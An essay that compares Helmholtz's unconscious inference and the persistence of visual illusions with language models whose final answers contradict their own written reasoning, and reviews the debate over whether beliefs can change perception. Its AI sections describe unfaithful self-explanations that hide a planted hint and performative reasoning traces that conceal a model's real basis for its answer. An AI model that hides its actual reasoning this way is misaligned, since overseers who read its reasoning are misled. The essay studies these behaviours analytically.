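# Helmholtz's unconscious inference as a model for AI answers that resist their own reasoning

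## What is being compared, and what would show that the comparison holds?

Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, introduced the term "unconscious inference" to the psychology of perception in the 1860s. It refers to conclusions about the world that people draw from past experience and present sensation without reasoning consciously, such as that one object is nearer than another. Helmholtz held that these conclusions persist even when people know they are wrong. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce something that looks similar. Many of them write out reasoning before they answer, and sometimes the answer contradicts the reasoning. Whether Helmholtz's idea helps explain such answers depends on what the two cases have in common.

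The standard human case is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length have small fins at their ends. The fins fold back along one line and splay outwards from the other, and the line with the splayed fins looks longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) notes that the lines still look unequal even after the viewer has measured them with a ruler.

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found a case in a language model that seems to match. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, logic problems with seven operations in sequence, each taking the previous result as one of its inputs. Some operations were familiar, such as AND and OR, and others had invented names. ZENT, for instance, returns True when exactly one of its two inputs is True, and the problem included a table of its results. The model wrote out its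 steps and got 31 of the 450 problems of this length wrong. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last step came out as True, but the model then gave False as its answer.

In both cases the working is correct and the result is wrong, but the kind of wrong result differs. Someone who has measured the lines with a ruler and then has to state which is longer will answer that neither is. Their belief is right, although the lines still look unequal. Claude Sonnet 4 got the stated answer wrong. A viewer who did the same would measure the lines, write down two equal numbers and then announce that the top line is longer, and people don't do that. For the comparison to work, something in the model has to correspond to how the lines look to the viewer, and it isn't obvious what.

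The logic problems are also an unusual case among models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) sorted about 168,000 steps at which a model's written reasoning did not match the internal signal of its coming answer. Open contradiction was less common than cases where the model had already settled on an answer and kept writing plausible-looking steps, in which a reader would notice nothing wrong.

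### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each such computation is called a forward pass. The text is converted into numbers, which pass through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the layer below. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they depend on the text. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. After each forward pass, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

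A model's answer can be changed in two ways. New text in the conversation immediately changes the activations, and may change the answer too. This is change by argument when the text works by giving reasons. Further training changes the weights slowly, over many examples. This change by training may alter an answer even when no argument can.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides, and answers 30 cm.

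This text informs the reader and also goes back into the model as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why that matters. Within a forward pass, information only moves up the layers, so a late layer's results can reach the early layers only if the model writes them down as a token and processes that token on the next pass. The text therefore serves as working memory, and on hard tasks a sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through it. On an easy task, the model may be able to reach the answer without the text. Even on a hard one, as Korbak and colleagues point out, other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

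A self-explanation is a model's statement, given before or after an answer, of why it gave that answer. The model generates this statement one probable token at a time, like all its output, which doesn't guarantee that the statement matches the activations behind the answer. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer. Suppose someone adds a false hint to the triangle problem that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. Barez and colleagues describe how a model might copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. The explanation would look like a calculation even though the hint had determined the answer.

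Researchers disagree about how often the text differs from the process. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares the text to "mumblings" whose meaning may be incidental to whatever reasoning occurred, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says "the model is reasoning like a human would".

### Opaque, involuntary, impenetrable

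An illusion can be resistant to correction in at least three senses, and the comparison with models quickly goes wrong if we confuse them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book on the structure of the mind shaped much of this discussion, listed them as separate features of perceptual systems.

A process is opaque if the person or system cannot observe how it reaches its result. Understanding speech is opaque because listeners are aware of a sentence's meaning but not of the stages of analysis that led to it. A process is involuntary if it runs whether or not anyone wants it to. For example, English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A process is impenetrable if its result does not change when the person or system learns, or argues, that the result is wrong.

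The Müller-Lyer illusion has all three features, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse, but other cases have one without another. Nobody can watch the process that brings a half-remembered actor's name to mind, yet a friend's correction is enough to dislodge the name, so the process is opaque but not impenetrable. A reader who meets the sentence "The old man the boats" involuntarily takes "the old man" as a person, but gives up that reading on learning that "man" is the verb. A spreadsheet with a faulty formula is impenetrable without being opaque. Anyone can inspect the formula, but even if the owner knows about the fault, the total stays wrong until someone edits the formula.

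Involuntariness is close to trivial for language models because the forward pass runs on whatever text is put in, so this feature cannot separate the answers that resist reasoning from those that don't. Whether the process behind an answer is opaque to the model is an open question, and unfaithful self-explanations are some evidence that it is. But opacity would not show that an answer resists correction. A model might be wholly unable to report how it reached an answer and still drop the answer as soon as its reasoning turned up a mistake, much like the person with the actor's name.

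### The argument and what would count against it

With the terms in place, the comparison comes down to a short argument:

1. A model's answer comes from a process that its words do not describe.
2. That process is closed to what the words say.
3. So the model's own reasoning cannot correct the answer.

The argument here depends entirely on the claim of closure. If words cannot affect the process, then reasoning in words cannot correct its result, however well or badly the words describe the process. The claim about description adds that someone reading the reasoning could not tell that it had no effect.

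The argument is false as a universal law. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who is cautious about what the written reasoning means, told Quanta Magazine that the first thing to know about it is that it works, in that models trained to reason this way get more answers right. But some answers, in some models, may come from a process that reasoning does not affect, and this narrower claim is worth testing to find out which answers those are and how many there are.

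If a model's self-explanations helped an outsider predict what it does next, that would be evidence against the claim that its words fail to describe the process. For example, if a model gives different heart disease verdicts for two patients whose records differ only in age, a faithful explanation has to mention age, because age made the difference. The example comes from *LLM Self-Explanations Help Predict Model Behavior* (2026), which reports that self-explanations do help predict a model's behaviour, and help more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Although between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were badly misleading, their overall predictive value is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's words never describe the process. It doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, though, because an explanation can name a factor that merely accompanies the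 real one and still allow quite good predictions.

The obvious test for closure is to change the written reasoning. If changing the 13 in the triangle problem to 16 moves the answer from 30 to 33, the step was what Barez and colleagues call causal, meaning that altering or removing it alters the answer. (A causal step can still belong to an unfaithful explanation, since something unmentioned may also have contributed.) If the answer stays at 30, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second way of reaching it. Barez and colleagues cite a case where the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from a model's working and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144, which it could have memorised. They also describe models that write a wrong hypotenuse of 16, then continue with the correct 13 and never flag the error. In that case the answer did not depend on the written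 value, and was better as a result.

A model's answer can change in response to text without following the reasoning in it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers gave models a correct worked solution but replaced its final sentence with one announcing a wrong answer. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the announcement 98% of the time, and Qwen3-14B, a larger one, did so 48% of the time. An answer that one sentence can flip is plainly not closed to words. But the earlier steps supported the right answer, and they had almost no effect on Mistral-7B, which copied the answer in the last sentence. For a model's reasoning to correct its answers, the answer has to follow the argument when the argument and such a cue disagree, and Qwen3-14B managed that in about half the cases. So the claim of closure holds up best in a narrower form, as closure to reasons, which can't be detected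 by a test that only shows that words have some effect.

The conclusion can also be tested directly, by looking for wrong answers that a model's reasoning corrects. On the whole, the logic problems count against the comparison, though they seemed to illustrate it. When Rao and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4 name the relevant row of the table and state the result at every step, its errors on a fresh set of seven-step problems fell from 34 in 300 to none. An illusion persists even when the viewer measures more carefully. It also persists when the viewer looks again, whereas only 46% of the original 31 mismatches recurred when the researchers reran the same problems with randomness at its minimum.

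They also showed the model its own 31 faulty transcripts, each in a new conversation, and asked what value the last step had computed. It answered correctly every time. This is weaker evidence against impenetrability than the other results, because a person under the Müller-Lyer illusion would also report the ruler's reading correctly while the lines still looked unequal. The test has to probe whatever went wrong in the first place, and reading a value from a line of text is easier than solving the problem.

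### The nearest published comparison

Two papers from late 2026 draw a comparison of this kind, both for models that accept images. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed two Claude models new drawings of 25 illusions and varied the question. When asked about the facts, such as which line is actually longer, the models gave the illusory answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it could reason first. When told the true answer and then asked how the picture looks, they gave the illusory answer in 71% to 89% of cases.

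People show the same split between what they believe and what they see. Watanabe likens the models' pattern to cognitive impenetrability, the psychologists' term for perception that knowledge cannot alter, but also suggests that the models may simply have learnt how people describe such figures. The data are not enough to decide between these explanations, though some results favour the second. For a few figures, the models reported the illusion just as readily in control drawings without the features that cause it.

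In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) tested models on a figure they are unlikely to have seen in training. A short slanted line points at the topmost of 11 dots, and people on average pick a dot between the fourth and the fifth. Five models erred in the same direction. Naming the illusion did not shift the answer, and neither did making the model reason step by step about what it saw. Stating the correct dot moved the average answer from 5.45 to 1.35. Watanabe and colleagues see a parallel with people who see an illusion while knowing that it is one. The parallel is loose on the key point, because an illusion looks the same to people even after they are told the truth.

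Neither paper deals with a model that contradicts its own written reasoning, so extending the comparison to that case is a hypothesis. With a picture, an experimenter can ask separately how things look and how they are, but a logic problem or a sum has no appearance to ask about. The likeliest substitute is the answer a model gives when it has no chance to reason, or one that researchers can read from its activations before the reasoning starts. For the comparison to hold, that early answer must be wrong, and the model must still give it after reasoning.

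## What did Helmholtz say about judgments that argument cannot undo?

Helmholtz set out his theory at length in the *Handbook of Physiological Optics*, which he completed in 1867, and returned to it in an 1878 lecture at the University of Berlin, known in English as *The Facts of Perception*. The theory begins with sensations, which he describes in the lecture as signs of things rather than images of them. An image has to resemble its object, as a statue resembles a person, but a sign only has to be the same whenever the same object acts on us in the same circumstances. The red colour and sweet taste of a ripe berry are nothing like the pigment and sugar that cause them. But the pigment and sugar develop together, so a person can learn to expect one sensation from the other.

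Such signs are useless to anyone who hasn't learnt what they stand for, and Helmholtz compared learning them to a child's learning its native language. Words are arbitrary, and nobody is born knowing them. German is a foreign language to a German child who grows up among French speakers and never hears it. Nobody can explain a child's first words to it, because until it understands some language, nobody can even tell it that the sounds are signs. It has to pick up the meanings from examples of their use. Adults understand the same words instantly, including shades of meaning that are hard to define, but don't know when, where or from which examples they learnt them.

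Helmholtz thought that people learn to see in much the same way. Perceptions leave traces in memory. Traces that recur regularly strengthen one another, while accidental variations fade, and what remains works like a rule. He described the use of this rule as a syllogism, an argument in which a general rule (the major premise) and a particular fact (the minor premise) yield a conclusion. Past experiences, now forgotten, make up the major premise, a new sensation supplies the minor one, and the person experiences the conclusion as something seen.

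The word "unconscious" is a little misleading here. Malcolm Lowe's translation of the lecture, *The Facts in Perception*, makes it clearer that the experiences behind the major premise entered consciousness as sensory observations when they occurred. People have since forgotten them, and may never have put them into words.

### A light that isn't there

A person who closes their eyes and presses on the right side of one eyeball sees a glow, and sees it on the left. Helmholtz explained its position in *Die Lehre von den Gesichtswahrnehmungen* ("The Theory of Visual Perceptions"), the part of the handbook that deals with perception. The eye's optics reverse the image, so light from an object on the left falls on the right side of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Millions of times in a person's life, activity in the nerve fibres there has gone with a bright object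 on the left. To cover the light or take hold of the object, the person had to reach to the left. Now the finger excites the same fibres, and the inference runs as it always has:

1. Whenever this sensation occurred before, there was something bright on the left.
2. The sensation is occurring now.
3. So there is something bright on the left.

The person sees a glow on the left without working through these lines, and keeps seeing it there even while knowing that a finger is causing it.

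Inference explains only where the person sees the glow, though. The person sees light, rather than hearing a sound, because the optic nerve produces sensations of light whether light, an electric current or a blow excites it. People had long believed that a pressed eye gives off real light, until Helmholtz's teacher, the physiologist Johannes Müller, showed that it doesn't.

A conclusion of this kind can be false even when the process has worked normally. Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, gives the modern example of a drawn dot with shading along its top, which looks hollow but seems to bulge outwards when you turn the page upside down. When light comes from above, as sunlight does, a shadow along the upper edge nearly always belongs to a hollow. Inferring a hollow from such a shadow therefore works well for real objects, though it fails for the drawing. Gigerenzer compares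 perception to a bet, and even a sensible bet sometimes loses.

### Can an inference be unconscious?

Many psychologists thought the theory contradicted itself. Their objection, as the historian of psychology Edwin Boring summed it up in 1942, was that an inference is supposed to be a conscious process, so it can be neither unconscious nor immediate.

Helmholtz's answer rests on a view of inference that he took from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In the stock example, all men are mortal, Caius is a man, and so Caius is mortal. The grounds for this conclusion are the many people who have died in the past. The general rule can't be what makes anyone sure that Caius is mortal, because nobody is entitled to say that *all* men are mortal unless they are already sure about Caius. The rule is a convenient way of remembering the past cases, and a person could go straight from those cases to Caius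 without ever forming it. Helmholtz thought this was the more usual way of inferring, and the original one.

Helmholtz's everyday example is predicting what an acquaintance will do. We may know that the man is ambitious, or a coward, and predict his decision quite reliably, although we couldn't say how we measure ambition or how much of it is enough to settle the matter. Our expectation comes from similar cases accumulated in memory. Conscious reasoning, on this view, repeats the same steps slowly and with checks. Stating the rule makes exceptions easier to notice and lets us pass the rule on to other people. *Die Lehre von den Gesichtswahrnehmungen* concedes that perception gets no such checking, but Helmholtz still considered it an inference because it goes from old cases to a new one.

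Whether this answers the objection depends on what an inference is. If inferring means getting from past cases to a new one, there is no contradiction. A critic who thinks it means *grasping* that one thing supports another will still object. Helmholtz was more careful on this point than his terminology suggests. In the handbook he conceded that there would probably always be some doubt about whether the two mental processes are alike. He claimed to be certain only that their results are alike, which is possible even if the processes work quite differently.

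By 1878, Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference". The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and his followers had used it for an idea that Helmholtz found "completely obscure and unjustified", and he wanted to avoid confusion. But he kept the theory. In the same passage he called these processes the real basis of all thought, and the second edition of the handbook still describes them as inductive inferences that people carry out unconsciously.

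### The sun still goes down

Helmholtz first used the sunset to show how hard it is to undo the results of these judgments. Every evening the sun appears to sink behind a still horizon, although we know that the sun is fixed and the horizon moves. Helmholtz wrote, in the handbook's 1925 English translation, that the results of such judgments are "impossible to get rid of" and that "the effect of them cannot be overcome".

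His second example comes from the theatre. A young actor who plays an old man well is an old man to the audience, as long as they go along with the impression and don't force themselves to remember the name in the programme. Their firm conviction that it is all a show does not hinder the fear or pity he makes them feel, as long as he stays in character.

The two examples support slightly different claims. Helmholtz allows that a theatre spectator can weaken the impression by deliberately thinking of the programme, though the feeling persists despite what the spectator knows. He mentions no comparable effort that would make the sunset look like a rising horizon, so the sunset is the better example of a result that knowledge can't change.

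The 1878 lecture gives a stranger case. Objects seem to be red or cold in themselves, though these qualities belong to our nervous system. Helmholtz says that "the illusion does not cease" when we know this, but it isn't obvious that anyone is making a mistake. In *Die Lehre von den Gesichtswahrnehmungen* he calls it senseless to ask whether vermilion, a red pigment, is really red or only looks it. Red is how normal eyes respond to the light that vermilion reflects, and a red-blind person who sees the pigment as black or a dark greyish yellow is responding correctly for their own eyes. Colour is therefore a poor model for an answer that stays wrong. The pressed eye is a much better one, because the person sees something bright on the left when nothing bright is there.

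In all of these cases, the appearance persists even though the belief does not. An astronomer watching a sunset believes that the horizon is moving, though the sun still appears to sink. Readers can easily miss this distinction because Helmholtz calls the process a judgment and its result a conclusion, words that normally refer to beliefs. Here they refer to how things appear. If they referred to beliefs, every astronomer would hold two contradictory beliefs about the sun and be unable to drop the false one, but no astronomer uses the false one to calculate anything. Most people once believed that the sun goes round the earth. Astronomy changed that belief, but sunsets looked the same afterwards. Similarly, Müller's work changed what physiologists believed about the pressed eye, but the glow still appeared in the same place.

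None of Helmholtz's examples matches Claude Sonnet 4's wrong answers on the logic problems, because the people in his examples still hold the right belief.

### Why does knowing better not help?

In *Die Lehre von den Gesichtswahrnehmungen*, Helmholtz wrote that the association of ideas that produces a perception goes on in the "dark background" of memory, and that its results therefore press themselves on consciousness as though an outside power beyond the control of our will had forced them on us. Later summaries of Helmholtz sometimes give a neurological reason instead, that the higher centres of the brain take no part in forming visual impressions.

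That "therefore" is too quick. The darkness may explain why the results feel imposed, but the results of an opaque process can still be corrected, as Helmholtz's own example of the acquaintance shows. He says that perception is exactly the same kind of case. Yet if we expect an ambitious man to stand for office and then hear that he has fallen seriously ill, our expectation changes at once, even though it came out of the same dark background.

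The handbook also says that people are bad at noticing their own sensations except as clues to objects. Before they have studied any physiology, they can describe the sensation from a pressed eye only by naming the place where its usual cause would be. Asked why they think there is something bright on the left, they can only reply that they see it there. They can't state the evidence without assuming the conclusion, so there would be no separate premise for anyone to dispute. Helmholtz uses this to explain why such judgments are hard to put into logical form. It doesn't seem to explain why they also resist argument, because physiologists can name the fibres and say what is exciting them, yet they see the glow in the same place as everyone else.

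The remaining explanation is the amount of experience behind the major premise. We judge where the glow is from millions of past cases, and a correct explanation doesn't add another case. Our expectations about an acquaintance rest on far fewer observations, and we learned much of what we know about other people through language. This is a reconstruction, since Helmholtz doesn't give this reason himself, but it fits his account of how the premises form. It also implies that new experience could change a judgment that argument cannot.

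### What new experience can change

Helmholtz and his translators describe these judgments in terms of compulsion and a power beyond the will. They don't call them "impenetrable", a term from later psychology that may not suit his theory as a whole. In *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, the philosopher Patton (2018) suggests reading him as an early defender of the opposite view, that thought can penetrate perception.

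The main evidence is a passage in the handbook about seeing in poor light. A viewer mistakes a distant light for a near one and can't make sense of the scene. Then they suddenly realize what they are looking at, and the scene changes to match. The new appearance is as compelling as any other, and the viewer can't get the old one back. Helmholtz reports the same of complicated drawings of crystals in a stereoscope, which shows each eye a separate flat picture so that the two combine into one scene with depth. As soon as the viewer understands which solid the lines depict, it stands out clearly.

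So understanding sometimes changes an appearance immediately and sometimes, as at sunset, doesn't change it at all. Past experience may explain the difference. A dim light could be a near lamp or a far one, and everyone has seen plenty of both, so a thought may be enough to switch between the two readings. But nobody has felt the ground turn under them at sunset. Understanding could then choose between readings that experience had already made available, but couldn't supply a new one. It is uncertain whether Helmholtz would have put it this way.

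Training is the other way perception can change, on Patton's reading of Helmholtz. Observers can learn to see a scene or hear a chord so differently that they can no longer perceive it as they did before, even back in the original situation. Helmholtz based a test on this. If experience can override something in a perception and turn it into its opposite, then that thing came from experience and isn't pure sensation. By this test, most of what we see of the position and distance of things is learnt, but the basic qualities of sensation are not. No listener can decide to hear a tuning fork's C as an F, for example. Similarly, suitable experience might in principle change where the glow from a pressed eye appears, but it couldn't turn the glow into a sound.

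Patton questions whether training of this sort shows that *thought* penetrates perception, since some of it may be mere conditioning. This doesn't weaken the comparison with language models, because conditioning would still be change by training.

Helmholtz remembered one such lesson from his own childhood, which Gigerenzer quotes from the handbook. As a boy in Potsdam, he walked past a chapel with people standing high up in the belfry, took them for dolls, and asked his mother to reach up and get them. He wrote that this mistake taught him the law of foreshortening in perspective. The boy believed what he saw, unlike the adult at sunset, who sees a false appearance without believing it. Helmholtz was unusual in remembering the occasion, since by his own theory we have forgotten most of the experiences that taught us to see.

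New experience doesn't always correct these judgments, however. Gigerenzer applies the theory to people who have lost a leg and still feel pain in the missing toes. The old rule, that activity in certain nerves means something is happening to that toe, is no longer true, and every day without the leg provides more evidence against it. If phantom pain is an unconscious inference, a learnt conclusion can persist for a long time despite contrary experience and argument.

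Helmholtz's opponents, whom he called nativists, denied that the inferences were learnt. The most prominent was the physiologist Ewald Hering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* explains that the two men agreed about the experimental results but disagreed about their cause. For instance, both accepted that the two eyes receive different images and that we see a single scene with depth. Hering thought this ability was inborn and developed as the child matured, like the ability to run, which practice improves but doesn't create. Helmholtz compared it to shaving in front of a mirror, which we have to learn because left and right in the mirror don't match what the hand feels.

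In the lecture, Helmholtz argued that an inborn mechanism explained very little. Perception was often more accurate than the proposed mechanisms allowed, so the nativists had to add that experience could overrule the mechanisms, and in that case experience might explain perception without them. He also pointed out that people born blind who gained their sight through an operation could not tell a circle from a square by eye until they had touched the shapes. Newly hatched animals were evidence for the other side, because many of them move about with great assurance before they have had time to learn anything. Helmholtz admitted that nobody knew what guided them.

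As Gigerenzer notes, Helmholtz would have said that each of us learns through experience that light comes from above, while others have since attributed this rule to evolution. If the rule evolved rather than being learned, it is less clear that an individual's experience could undo it.

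## Does knowing better leave human perception unchanged?

Helmholtz noticed that some appearances persist even when we know they are wrong, but he never clearly explained why. In 1983 Jerry Fodor offered an explanation. He argued that perception is the work of modules, specialized systems that each handle one kind of input, such as sights or spoken language. A module uses the current stimulus and its own stored information about stimuli of that kind, and has little or no access to anything else the person knows. Fodor called this restriction encapsulation and considered it the essence of a module.

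If vision is encapsulated, we should expect the Müller-Lyer illusion to persist even after someone measures the lines. The visual module receives the two lines with their fins and represents one as longer. The ruler measurement goes to the systems people reason with, where it outweighs how the lines look, and the person concludes that they are equal. Neither the measurement nor the conclusion reaches the visual module, so the lines still look unequal.

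The illusion became the standard example because it is so easy to know better. By the 1980s it was well known to people interested in psychology. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, quote Fodor's 1984 challenge to those who thought that beliefs affect everything we see. He asked why, if that were so, knowing that the lines are the same length doesn't make them look the same length.

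False beliefs may also fail to change what people see. *When stripes in clothes deceive* (2026) tested an illusion named after Helmholtz, in which horizontal stripes make a shape look thinner. On average, participants from two cultures saw a striped dress as thinner than an identical plain one, although some believed that stripes make things look wider.

Fodor's opponents also drew on Helmholtz. In 1947 Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that the effect was stronger in poor children than in wealthy ones. Bruner concluded that perceiving is a kind of problem solving, in which needs and expectations supply part of the input, and he credited Helmholtz with the idea that the inference is unconscious. Helmholtz had also believed that what we perceive can persist when we know better, and Fodor's side took up that part of his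 view.

### Where beliefs can act

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a narrower thesis than Fodor's. In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999), he conceded that vision as a whole is open to influence from beliefs. Someone who recognizes a figure across the street as Ms Jones, for example, may be relying on what they know about her habits. But he thought beliefs could act only before and after early vision, the stage that works out the three-dimensional shapes of surfaces. They can direct attention beforehand and help to identify what the person is looking at afterward, but Pylyshyn held that they cannot alter the results of early vision itself.

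He counted a belief as altering a result only if the change made sense given what the belief was about. Understanding a newspaper is penetrable in this sense, because readers who learn something new interpret the story to fit what they have learnt. Squinting also changes what people see, but the blur doesn't follow from anything they believe.

Pylyshyn also doubted that early vision resembles reasoning at all. When one object partly covers another, we see the covered object as continuing behind the first. In a drawing by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, a partly covered figure has complete octagons on either side, so a sensible guess is that it is an octagon too. People instead see a complicated, lopsided shape. If early vision doesn't use evidence in the picture, "inference" is at best a loose name for the process. Pylyshyn thought that early vision follows fixed rules, which suit the geometry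 of the world well enough to look intelligent.

The Müller-Lyer illusion can't establish all of this, because it shows only that one belief fails to change one appearance. Other beliefs could still change other appearances. Helmholtz's drawings of crystals seem to be an example, since they stand out in depth as soon as the viewer understands them. Pylyshyn replies to such examples that a hint directs the viewer's attention or helps them identify what is there, but leaves early vision unchanged.

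### Do backpacks make hills look steeper?

Experiments in the following years seemed to contradict this view. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that reported that beliefs, desires, emotions and the like affect what people see. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), they argued that none of these papers provided compelling evidence, and they traced the reported effects to six pitfalls in the experiments. Their thesis was broader than Pylyshyn's because it covered conscious visual experience as well as early vision.

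Volunteers often guess what an experiment is about and adjust their answers to suit. Bhalla and Proffitt found in 1999 that people wearing heavy backpacks judged a hill to be about 5 degrees steeper than people without them, as though the effort of climbing altered its appearance. In *Who Is Being Deceived?*, Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009) told some backpack wearers, as a cover story, that the pack held equipment for monitoring them during the climb. These participants' estimates were no different from those of people without a backpack. The highest estimates came from backpack wearers who were not given the cover story, guessed the experiment's purpose and thought the pack had affected them.

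The purpose of such an experiment isn't hard to guess. In *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort*, 14 students read a description of a similar experiment in which people judged distances while wearing a backpack. Nine predicted the result the experimenters were looking for, and the other five expected some effect but didn't say in which direction. So a person's report about the hill can change even though, as far as anyone can tell, the hill looks the same to them as before.

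Another pitfall is that two pictures chosen for their different meanings may also differ in light and shade. Many considered Levin and Banaji's pictures of a Black face and a White face the best evidence against encapsulation. The pictures have the same average brightness, but readers could see for themselves that the Black face looks darker. Firestone and Scholl blurred both pictures until most viewers no longer noticed a racial difference. In one experiment, 47 of the 65 viewers who judged the blurred faces to be of the same race and passed the other checks still judged the image made from the Black face to be darker. In a repeat with new viewers, 41 of 63 did.

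Firestone and Scholl acknowledge that race may still affect how the sharp pictures look, but the pictures no longer provide evidence that it does. Their wider claim is harder to assess because they and others had directly retested only a fraction of the reported effects. For the rest, Firestone and Scholl argue that one of the pitfalls *could* explain the result. This is a good reason to demand better experiments, but it doesn't establish what the results would be.

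### Lupyan's reply

The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2017), in *Not even wrong*, accepted that some of the studies were flawed but rejected the conclusion. He disagreed with Firestone and Scholl mainly about attention. They don't count an effect as penetration if it works only by shifting people's attention, because they consider this much like turning off the lights. Darkness looks the same whether someone flipped the switch on purpose or by accident, so the intention changes the input to vision but not how vision handles it.

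Lupyan (2017), in *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know*, accepts that attending to a place does not count as cognitive penetration. Attending to the left helps people see anything on the left, whatever their reason for attending there. But people can also attend to a kind of thing. Hearing the word "dog" makes dogs easier to see, and the benefit depends on what the word means. This looks like penetration by Pylyshyn's own standard, since the change in perception fits the content of what the person has in mind.

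Fodor had mocked arguments of this sort by comparing them to a man who claims he can control his heart rate by thought, but does it by touching his toes a hundred times. Lupyan answers with the placebo effect. People who wrongly believed they had received a painkiller felt less pain from an electric shock, and their heart rate fell. A drug that blocks the body's own opioids eliminated both effects. The belief worked through the opioids, so their role doesn't show that the belief had no effect. Lupyan thinks that knowledge affects perception through attention in the same way.

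Lupyan also offers demonstrations. One is an arrangement of lines that most people take for a flat pattern, though it can also look like a raised letter E. Of 50 people shown it without prompting, 22 saw the letter. He told another 50 that it was possible to see a letter, and about 92% of them did. Another picture contains a trumpet reduced to patches of pure black and white. About 10% of people spot it unaided, and about 40% do once they are told that the picture contains a musical instrument. He also includes a photograph that seems to show an ordinary brick wall. After learning what else is in it, he found it almost impossible to see the picture as he had at first.

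The result for the letter E depends on what people say they see, and someone who hears that a letter is there has a reason to say they see it. Firestone and Scholl could also object that a hint makes a shape easier to recognize without changing how it looks. Images like the trumpet are better evidence against that objection. People who see such an image as meaningful get better at judging whether two such images are identical, and their brains' electrical response differs early in visual processing.

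The two sides also explain the Necker cube differently. This line drawing of a transparent cube seems to flip between two orientations, and people can flip it at will. Firestone and Scholl hold that people do this by shifting attention from one corner to another, because the corner they attend to tends to look nearer. Lupyan cites experiments in which intending to see one orientation mattered considerably more than where people looked. Intention mattered just as much when the cube was so small that shifting attention across it should have made little difference.

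More experiments could settle part of this dispute, for instance by keeping people's attention fixed while changing what they believe. Firestone and Scholl admit that their case about attention has less experimental support than the rest. But part of the dispute is about where seeing ends. If recognizing a trumpet is part of seeing it, a word can change what people see, but if recognition comes afterwards, as Pylyshyn thought, the same result doesn't contradict his view.

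None of Lupyan's demonstrations makes a persistent illusion disappear. His pictures can be seen in more than one way, and the hint supplies or favours a reading that fits the picture at least as well. Learning that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal gives a person no new way to see them. Helmholtz's own examples divide in roughly the same way. There is some evidence that past experience limits what a hint can do. *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults* (Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues, 2014) used photographs reduced to black and white, like the trumpet. Cues that help American adults recognise such pictures often failed with adults of the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people who see few modern images.

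### Does the illusion depend on where people grow up?

A newly acquired belief and a childhood spent in one kind of landscape are very different influences on perception. The philosopher Robert McCauley and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this difference central to the dispute about Fodor in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion* (2006). They call penetration synchronic if it happens within seconds of learning something and diachronic if it takes weeks or longer. This is close to the distinction between change by argument and change by training, although they sort changes by duration rather than cause. They knew of no evidence that anything penetrates the Müller-Lyer illusion synchronically, but they thought evidence of diachronic penetration had existed since the 1960s.

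In 1966, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits published a study of illusions in 17 cultures. The Müller-Lyer illusion was strong among college students in Evanston, Illinois, and much weaker in many other groups. The San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see it. Segall and his colleagues suggested that carpentry explained the difference. The line with splayed fins resembles the far corner of a room seen from inside, and the other line resembles the near corner of a building seen from outside. If two lines take up the same space in an image, the one farther away must be longer. People who live among right-angled walls, unlike people who live in round huts, would learn to apply this rule to the drawing, much as Helmholtz would have expected.

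If so, the illusion that McCauley and Henrich call Fodor's showcase example weakens an important part of his argument. He wanted perception to give scientists with rival theories a common set of observations, which is harder to defend if people from different places see different things. But McCauley and Henrich attribute the differences to experience in the first two decades of life, so even on their interpretation, the data don't show whether an adult who already sees the illusion could lose it.

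Amir and Firestone think the cultural explanation is almost certainly false. (The WEIRD in their title stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of societies that supply most of psychology's volunteers.) They point out that even the earliest field studies contradict it. In 1901 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that he had asked people on Murray Island, in the Torres Strait, to move a sliding panel until the two lines looked equal. All of them showed the illusion, though less strongly than English adults. He later found that the Toda, a herding people in India, also showed less of it than the English, while the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungle there, showed more than anyone else he tested.

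Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports Amir and Firestone's finding that the researchers behind the 1960s data had discarded inconvenient data points and failed to run appropriate statistical tests. A good deal of newer evidence also suggests that the illusion doesn't require carpentry. It works with curves, with dots in place of lines, and by touch. Birds, fish and insects seem to fall for it, and so do children born blind who have just gained sight through surgery.

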